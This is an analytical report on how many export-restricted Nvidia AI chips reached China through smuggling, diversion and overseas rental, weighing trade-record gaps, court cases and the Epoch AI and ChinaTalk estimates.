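Goods that only change planes in a country may not appear in its export figures, since many countries leave such cargo out of their trade statistics. This would explain a gap in the records, but it wouldn't show that the shipment was legal. A server can pass through an airport's free trade zone, be left out of the statistics for ordinary reasons, and still reach China illegally.

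Two recent seizures show how smugglers could deliberately create a gap in trade records by mislabelling servers. In June 2026, Malaysian customs found 72 AI servers described as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipment was worth S$16.7 million, or US$13 million according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). In October, officers found another 30 servers, worth $12.2 million, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) quotes officials who link both cases to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts.

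The October servers were worth about $407,000 each and the June ones about $181,000. At those values, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 8,000 to 18,000 servers, compared with 102 in the two seizures. Both seizures came after the period Juniewicz studied, so they are better evidence for the method of concealment than for the $3.2 billion figure.

False prices can also create a gap. Chinese companies have sometimes overstated what they paid for imports to move money past the country's capital controls. This raises the recorded value of China's imports without any extra servers arriving.

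Freight and ordinary shipping delays are too small to matter, so the main alternatives to smuggling are differences in codes, origin and route. If Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore come to much less than $3.2 billion, they can't contain all the missing machines. Earlier years provide another test, because a fixed difference in bookkeeping should have produced a similar proportional gap before the export controls. But even if the earlier gap was smaller, a real increase in Malaysian server production could have widened it without any smuggling. The gap is good evidence that a lot of computer hardware reached China from Malaysia outside Malaysia's recorded exports to China, but weaker evidence that all of it was restricted.

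### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

Imports into Malaysia are even harder to interpret, because the customs codes don't distinguish GPUs from other computer equipment. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports that in January 2025 Malaysia received $1.12 billion of what press reports called GPUs from Taiwan, eight times as much as a year before. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives figures of $2.74 billion for April and $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year. The interpretation of these Taiwanese government numbers came from a post on X.

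Suspicion of smuggling was reasonable, since Malaysia was already under American pressure to watch its chip trade. But Malaysia was also building data centers very quickly. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* put investment in them at more than $25 billion over 18 months, enough to account for several billion dollars of servers. Buyers may also have been hurrying to import chips before May 15, 2025, when a US rule limiting chip exports to Malaysia was due to take effect, though the government withdrew it just before then. And some of the equipment may have gone to Malaysian factories for processing before legal export.

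Chinese companies can also use chips that stay in Malaysia. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's government was looking into a report in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models in Malaysian data centers, and planned to take the finished models home. The only trace in either country's customs records would be the original delivery of the servers.

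All these explanations predict the same rise in Taiwan's exports, so we can't use the rise to tell which is right. The gap between Malaysia and China helps a little. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap were diverted AI servers, it would equal only half of what Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in those four months. At least half of the equipment therefore either didn't go on to China or went by routes that the comparison misses.

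The uncertainty itself is expensive for Malaysia. Banks had put about half of the financing deals for Malaysia's planned data centers on hold by November 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

### From dollars to shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The figures come from its AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Juniewicz introduced in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the explorer combines customs records with data on domestic production. The production data are essential for China because Huawei chips made and installed there never cross a border.

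Customs offices report dollars, so an estimate of compute has to divide them by a price per H100e, which varies a great deal between chips. The table uses Epoch AI's prices for the first three and the midpoint of its price range for the B200:

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 | 26,000 |
| H100 or H200 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 | 40,000 |
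| H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 | 12,500 |
| B200 | $37,200 | 2.53 | $14,700 | 68,000 |

A dollar spent on B200s bought more than five times as much compute as a dollar spent on H20s. The H20 was the main chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2024, so applying one world price for compute to all imports would overstate how much compute China bought legally and understate how much the United States bought. The right price also depends on the date, because $1 billion spent on B200s bought about 2.6 times as much compute as the same amount spent on A100s three years earlier.

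Complete servers introduce another error, because dividing their customs value by the price of a bare chip gives too many chips.

A 10% share would have been about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, well above the 1.12 million in Epoch AI's ownership data. The difference is probably in part because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. The explorer's estimates are by location, however, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia should count as Malaysian.

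### Single shipments

Some countries' customs records are available shipment by shipment, often through commercial data vendors. They can list the seller, buyer, date and price, and sometimes the exact chip. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used these records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

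An earlier investigation found chips worth even less. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that began by tracking Russian mercenaries, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. On one route, A100s went from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Etron, a Vietnamese company, and then to a similarly named company in Suzhou.

The Malaysian gap is about 240 times as large as the total in the C4ADS shipments, although C4ADS covered three transit countries and an extra year. Most of the difference could be because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, which would exclude a box labeled "computer components". Neither of the false descriptions given for the servers in the two Malaysian seizures would have led a researcher to an Nvidia chip.

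The effect is easy to calculate:

value found = value diverted × share with available records × share of those that name the chip

If $3.2 billion of chips had moved, and researchers could get records for 10% of them, and 4% of those records named the chip, they would find $12.8 million, almost exactly what C4ADS found. If only $500 million had moved, they would find about the same amount with records for 27% of the chips and 10% of those records naming the chip, which is also believable. The shipment findings therefore don't show whether the Malaysian figure is about right or several times too high. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the true volume.

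Missing records may not explain the whole ratio. The gap may include ordinary servers and the false differences described above, and it counts whole servers, while many of the C4ADS records may be for chips alone. The average shipment that C4ADS found was worth $268,000, the price of about eleven H100s. Smugglers who name a restricted chip on a customs form are probably less careful than others, so the known shipments may be a poor guide to how the larger operations work.

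For an investigator, though, $13.4 million of shipments linked to named companies may be more useful than a $3.2 billion gap. A prosecutor can ask a particular company where it got the chips and who received them, and an export-control agency can blacklist it. The gap doesn't identify suspects, but it does give an idea of the scale of diversion, which the shipment records can't because nobody knows what fraction of the total they represent.

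C4ADS also searched Chinese government records for purchases of restricted chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is tiny, but purchase records are better evidence of who ended up with the chips than records of a shipment to a trading company in Hong Kong.

### How much compute $3 billion would buy

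If the gap really does represent $3 billion of smuggled AI hardware, that money would buy 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, assuming nothing was spent on the rest of the servers. The total would instead be about 79,000 H100e if all the chips were A100s, or about 204,000 H100e if they were all B200s.

Prices for whole servers give lower figures. The servers in the October seizure were valued at $407,000 each, or about $51,000 per GPU, since AI servers usually hold eight. At that price, $3 billion would buy 59,000 GPUs, equal to 59,000 H100e if they are H100s or 149,000 H100e if they are B200s. The Chinese universities in the C4ADS study paid about $30,000 per chip, at which $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100e if the chips were H100s or H200s.

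A reasonable range is therefore 60,000 to 200,000 H100e, with a central guess near 100,000 because H100s and H200s made up most of Nvidia's unrestricted sales during much of the period. This range covers only the uncertainty about chips and prices. If half of the $3 billion was ordinary servers or bookkeeping differences, the range would fall to between 30,000 and 100,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, more than three times the top of the higher range, so it depends heavily on evidence other than the Malaysian trade figures.

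## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute. This is the most detailed public estimate, and it covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

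Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, one based on diversion from the legal supply chain and the other on resale in China. The diversion estimate starts with alleged smuggling cases and scales them up to allow for undiscovered ones. The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Many of these dealers advertise, because reselling export-controlled chips is legal inside China.

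### The known cases

Epoch AI collected public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged shipments total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000 H100e) make up 89% of this computing power. The other ten cases range from six A100s linked to a college student to about 10,000 H100s linked to Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

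Even these figures are partly estimates, because the allegations often give a dollar value and no list of chips. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes 80,000 chips, half of them B200s and the rest roughly equal to an H100:

40,000 × 2.53 + 40,000 × 1 ≈ 141,000 H100e

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other men, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers and that brokers then moved most of them to China.

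The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025, or about 29,000 H100e if the mix of chips was the same. But prosecutors also argue that the buyer couldn't have stored or used everything it ordered, so Epoch AI assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers reached China. Later reporting fits this. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the buyer was OBON, a company in Bangkok. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

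*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, in a scheme that began around October 2023. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, which could delay the release of better figures. Supermicro is not one of the three defendants. When earlier reports linked its servers to smuggling, the company said it follows all US export control requirements.

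Surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on dummy servers (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). An inspector who checked only the stickers would have concluded that no servers were missing.

### The missing Megaspeed chips

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is weaker. The 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of cases are only the difference between the 136,000 GPUs the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia's inspectors cataloged. Inspectors can miss chips stored in a warehouse they didn't visit, so the model's range for the number that went to China runs from zero to all 50,000.

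Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and, according to Grunewald, now says it can account for "substantially" all of the chips, but it has given no count for those sites. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company "counted every one". If these statements are right, most or all of the 111,000 H100e should be removed from the list. But Grunewald also cites a report that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. The Information, a technology news site, has reported that Megaspeed either rented its chips to Chinese customers or shipped them into China. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

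Nvidia's count would be more convincing if an outsider had done it, because the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

The American investigation has not yet produced a number either. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to the timeline in Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. American and Singaporean officials later inspected the company, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges and gave no chip count in their November statement on the case (Department of Justice, 2026), as *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) points out. Singapore police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations there continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details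 of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Jensen Huang testified before two House committees on December 1. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questions, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang had earlier denied any smuggling with certainty, as CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* documents. The reported admission adds little to estimates of smuggling, which all already assume that some chips got through. Huang couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs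 Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Testimony from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, may matter more for the count. Nvidia and the US government both say it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter said he ordered the block in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also said Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. Megaspeed could therefore have kept receiving chips after June, and Nvidia's sales records might not show all of them.

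Better records may become available. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on December 3 that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### From known cases to a total

The diversion estimate works roughly like this:

total smuggled = alleged compute × share that is real and reached China ÷ detection rate

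The middle of Epoch AI's range for Supermicro is 75% of the alleged servers, or about 106,000 H100e. The middle for Megaspeed is half of the missing chips, or 55,000. The remaining cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate, which leaves 153,000. The result then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
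|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws every input from a range, has a somewhat lower median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone, as in the table, nearly reproduces that interval, so most of the uncertainty comes from that input.

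The study's main text puts the detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% and a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the model used. If the rate is as likely to be a given multiple above the median as the same multiple below it, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is about 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, where the discounted total is 255,000 at a rate of 60% and 190,000 at 80%.

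Epoch AI also says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000. The diversion estimate doesn't support that much confidence, because its interval starts at 180,000. The discounted total at a 25% detection rate falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 if Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, and rises to about 790,000 if all 50,000 chips went to China.

### Where the detection rate comes from

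Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at about 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves false paperwork and shell companies.

It also argues that detecting a smuggler is easier than stopping a shipment. An investigator who obtains a smuggler's accounts can discover two years of earlier deliveries, far more than a customs officer learns by intercepting one truck. In the Supermicro case, for example, a single indictment covers billions of dollars of servers.

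The comparison with tax is still doubtful. A tax authority can audit a random sample of taxpayers to see how much its ordinary checks missed, but American officials can't inspect a random sample of data centers in China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in 2025. That suggests the detection rate is lower for chip smuggling than for tax evasion. Investigations also take time, and chips that crossed the border in December 2025 had only four months to turn up in a public case before Epoch AI published its estimate.

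The share of smuggling schemes detected may also differ from the share of smuggled compute detected. Suppose smugglers ran three large schemes of 100,000 H100e each and 300 small ones of 1,000 each. If investigators found two of the large schemes and ten of the small ones, they would have found 4% of the schemes but 35% of the compute. Large schemes are probably easier to notice because they need more electricity, money and people, so the share of compute detected could be well above the share of schemes detected.

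Fixing the detection rate at 25% also means that every smuggled chip that comes to light adds four to the estimated total, even though finding a chip doesn't change how many were smuggled. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The claim comes from two people who know her, and some of these chips may be the same as Megaspeed's. Suppose that none are, that each chip is worth one H100e, and that 80% of them are counted, the usual adjustment for accuracy. Keeping the 25% rate would then add about 770,000 H100e to the total.

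But the model already assumed that about 460,000 H100e of smuggled chips were still hidden. The new chips could all be part of that amount, in which case the total would stay at 610,000 and the detection rate would rise to

(153,000 + 192,000) ÷ 610,000 ≈ 57%.

The right answer is probably between these two. A case that large would suggest that analysts had underestimated undetected smuggling, but by much less than the fixed rate implies. Updating the 2026 estimate with newer cases therefore requires changing the detection rate too.

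### Counting dealers in China

The resale estimate avoids the detection rate by starting with the market itself. Epoch AI borrowed its basic method from Grunewald and Fist:

chips sold = number of dealers × chips per dealer

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers advertising restricted Nvidia chips in China and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches of Chinese websites. They reasoned that the true number could be half or double this, and settled on a range of 38 to 150. For sales, they used a range from 17 to 1,000 chips a month per dealer, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. The middle values, again taking the square root of the two ends multiplied together, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips a year:

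75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Multiplying the low ends together gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The simulated range is narrower, though still very wide. Its width depends on how closely the dealers' sales are assumed to move together. Applying one randomly drawn average to every dealer would make the range unrealistically wide, because a high draw would raise all their sales at once. If each dealer's sales varied independently, the range would be too narrow, because high sales at some dealers would offset low sales at others. Epoch AI compromises by assuming that market conditions affect all dealers but that each dealer's sales also vary individually.

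For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because journalists had reported less about them. It also allowed for much larger sales between April and July, when Nvidia couldn't sell the H20 to China without a license. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in those months, nearly $400 million of them through a single company called Gate of the Era. To account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and divided dealer sales by 0.82, which raised the total by about a fifth.

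The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Advertised stock provides a rough check on the model's estimate. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Listings that stated a quantity averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for individual chips. Applying those averages to all the listings gives a total of nearly 100,000 GPUs. But the quantities came from a single online forum, and some listings were probably fake. The total also covers GPUs advertised on one date, while the model estimates sales over a year.

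Dealers are hard to count for similar reasons. One dealer can run several online shops, and a large smuggler with regular customers doesn't need to advertise. Dealers may also sell to each other, so the same chip can be counted in two or three dealers' sales. The study doesn't explicitly correct for this, so the resale estimate could be too high.

### Why the blend looks more certain than its parts

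Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities.

| Estimate | Median H100e | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 8.9 |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 10 |
| Blend | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 |

The blend's interval is narrower than either of the others. Each simulated result is a weighted average of one draw from the diversion estimate and one from the resale estimate, and a very high draw from one is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. Averaging also raises the median, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and one such value can raise an average much more than a low value can reduce it. The blend's median is therefore closer to the resale median, even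 though the diversion estimate has more weight.

Narrowing the interval is justified if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Epoch AI's simulation probably treats them as independent, because weighting the diversion estimate at 60% and the resale estimate at 40%, with independent draws, comes very close to the published median and interval. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval from 200,000 to 1.9 million.

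The truth is probably between these extremes, because the two estimates share some of their evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, though they make up only about 3% of the alleged compute. The larger overlap may be between the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report. Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers in that report, including Gate of the Era, and some of their servers may be the same ones that prosecutors traced. Both estimates also depend on what journalists happened to investigate, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow, especially at the top.

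### How the estimates have grown

In 2023, analysts mostly asked what large-scale smuggling might look like. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described smuggling as limited at the time and set out scenarios in which people linked to China tried to increase it. In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort.

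By June 2025 their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, eleven times as many, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Most of the estimate comes from the dealer calculation, but Grunewald and Fist also considered a route in which smugglers set up a real cloud company in Southeast Asia, buy large numbers of chips for it and send some of them on to China. They gave this route only a 20% chance of being important in 2024. The two largest cases that Epoch AI later listed both look more like this route than like small dealers, although the Megaspeed allegation remains unproven. Estimates based mainly on small dealers may therefore have missed an important part of the trade.

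*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS paper's estimate to 2025. It added a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the paper's 140,000 for 2024, for a total of 452,000. The Supermicro indictment alone raised the 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000. The analysis calculated the interval for the two years, about 194,000 to 1.3 million, by adding the two low ends and then the two high ends. This method is right only if the errors for the two years are perfectly correlated.

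The estimates agree better on the number of chips than on their computing power:

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The earlier estimates are from Grunewald and Fist for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. The rows don't add up exactly, partly because the median of a total isn't the sum of the medians. Over both years, Epoch AI's estimates are higher than the earlier ones by 23% for the number of chips and 47% for computing power.

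The extra difference comes from assumptions about the mix of smuggled chips. A B200 has about eight times the computing power of an A100, so analysts who agree on the number of chips can still disagree widely on their total computing power. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while the share is about 67% in the CNAS figures, which include more A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Epoch AI's average is therefore 1.7 H100e per chip, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.4, which accounts for nearly half of the difference between their 2025 figures. Some evidence supports the higher average. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular chip on the gray market, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s.

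The same issue affects the 452,000 total, because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e. With the CNAS mix of chips, they would equal about 103,000 H100e, and the total would fall to roughly 415,000.

### How much the agreement is worth

The three estimates are closely related, so the overlap between their intervals is only weak confirmation. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales, and ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result for 2024 directly. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. Grunewald, Fist and the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria also commented on Epoch AI's study before publication, which probably improved it but made the three estimates less independent. If the Wall Street Journal's count of dealers was misleading, all three are wrong in the same direction.

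More independent evidence is scarce. Customs records show the unexplained $3 billion of server trade between Malaysia and China, but this covers only one route and may include ordinary servers. Records of purchases inside China could provide another check. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Records like these could show where smuggled chips ended up, but there are too few so far to estimate a total.

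Nvidia's sales provide a rough upper limit. Most smuggled chips should be among the 3.36 million H100e that Epoch AI's ownership data couldn't assign to China or to a named company at the end of 2025. The median smuggling estimate would be about a fifth of that amount, which is plausible. The high end of 1.6 million would be almost half, leaving the rest for all the smaller cloud companies, government projects and ordinary businesses that bought AI chips. To reach the high end, smugglers would also have had to buy about $28 billion of hardware at the roughly $18,000 per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, eleven times the value of the servers in that case. The high end is possible, but it requires either several more schemes of Supermicro's size that nobody has made public or a very large number of small ones.

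## How much compute can China use, and how much of it is visible?

Chinese companies can buy foreign AI chips legally, buy smuggled ones, buy chips designed in China, or rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk in 2026 estimated the total from all these sources at about 2.8 million H100e, roughly a seventh of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Only about half of this appears in sales figures as Chinese, and the rest is smuggled or rented.

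### The parts of the total

The table compares ChinaTalk's figures with those of Epoch AI, which counts only chips inside China. The last column grades how directly the evidence measures each part.

| Part | ChinaTalk, H100e | 90% range | Epoch AI, H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 400,000 | Good |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 710,000 | Fair |
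| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 660,000 | Poor |
| All chips inside China | 1.82 million | | 1.77 million | |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Not counted | Very poor |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million | | |

ChinaTalk again got its range for the total by adding up the low ends and the high ends separately. If the errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2 million to 4 million.

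The evidence on legal imports is good because most of these chips were models that Nvidia made specially for China. The H20 accounts for nearly half of the compute, with about 1.5 million chips. The estimate of roughly 198,000 A100s bought before the 2022 controls is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere at the time.

Huawei's Ascend chips make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. Nine smaller companies supply the rest, led by Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, whose 470,000 chips provide only 70,500 H100e.

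Many of the Huawei chips are Chinese only in design. TSMC made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for intermediaries that passed them on to Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, which has two dies. ChinaTalk's count of Huawei chips needs far fewer:

600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies

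TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Huawei chip in the count. The real share is lower because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC also makes Ascend dies, but nobody has published a reliable split. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C. If all the 910Cs and none of the 910Bs used TSMC dies, those dies would account for about 500,000 H100e. The evidence for that split is poor, and the figure could be at most 700,000. The split doesn't affect China's total, which already includes these chips, but it does affect how much Huawei can make once the foreign parts run out.

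### Why the published totals differ

Epoch AI says the 660,000 H100e it estimates were smuggled would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million, and almost all of the difference is rented chips, which Epoch AI leaves out. Without them, the two totals differ by at most 50,000 H100e. Both are then close to the roughly 2 million implied by China's 10% share in Epoch AI's chip import data.

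Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's totals for chips inside China agree closely partly because two differences roughly cancel. Epoch AI counts about 210,000 H100e more in smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts about 190,000 H100e more from Chinese designers because it includes the nine smaller companies, while Epoch AI includes only Huawei. ChinaTalk's figure for legal imports is also 60,000 H100e higher. AMD chips explain about a third of that gap, and A100s sold before Epoch AI's data begin probably explain much of the rest.

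ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree about the evidence only on smuggled chips. Combining ChinaTalk's wider coverage with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate gives 2.02 million H100e inside China, almost exactly a third of it smuggled. Adding rented chips brings the total to about 3.05 million.

In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The share is 52% in ChinaTalk's figures and 55% with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. These estimates are broadly consistent, since ChinaTalk's own ranges imply a share between about 37%, if smuggling and remote access are both at their low ends, and 70%, if both are at their high ends.

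Some chips could be counted as either smuggled or remotely accessed. Megaspeed, for example, rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If its 50,000 missing chips turn out to be in a Malaysian data center with Chinese customers, the smuggling estimate should fall and the remote access estimate should rise by the same amount, leaving China's usable compute unchanged.

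### Rented chips

Remote access is the least observed part of the total. Renting compute was generally legal before the American rule of November 2026, so there are few criminal cases to count. It also involves no hardware crossing the Chinese border. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

ChinaTalk instead listed known and suspected clusters, estimated a range for each, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Some smaller facilities have confirmed chip counts. For data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, the ranges come from tender documents and press reports. The multiplier for undiscovered clusters is a guess, as is the detection rate for smuggling.

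In December 2025, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 38,000 H100e, so reaching ChinaTalk's median would take 27 deals of that size. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years. An analyst who counts such contracts in full would include chips that nobody has installed yet.

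*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets upper and lower limits on the amount. The upper limit starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute, and 11 million after subtracting what the leading American AI developers use. Sorting through the owners that Epoch AI lists as "Other" leaves about 9 million. China would reach that limit only if it rented every available chip, so the limit is very weak evidence of actual use.

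King's lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from reported rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that limit if the reports are accurate, but this would mean journalists had found nearly all the deals. If ChinaTalk's median is right, they found about two-thirds. That share is much higher than the 25% Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, but it is believable because the rentals were legal and involved some large, well-known companies.

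King also says that even modest rentals could be raising China's compute by over 60%. King seems to leave smuggled chips out of the starting total. An extra 670,000 H100e is 60% of 1.12 million, Epoch AI's figure for China's legal imports and Huawei chips, but only 37% of the 1.8 million inside China with smuggled chips included.

The US government doesn't seem to have a better number, or at least hasn't published one. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas. The Commerce Department didn't say how much compute was involved when it announced its rule on remote access in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Crawford cites a Reuters report that the new limits could delay some Chinese model releases,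 which is some indirect evidence that the amount matters.

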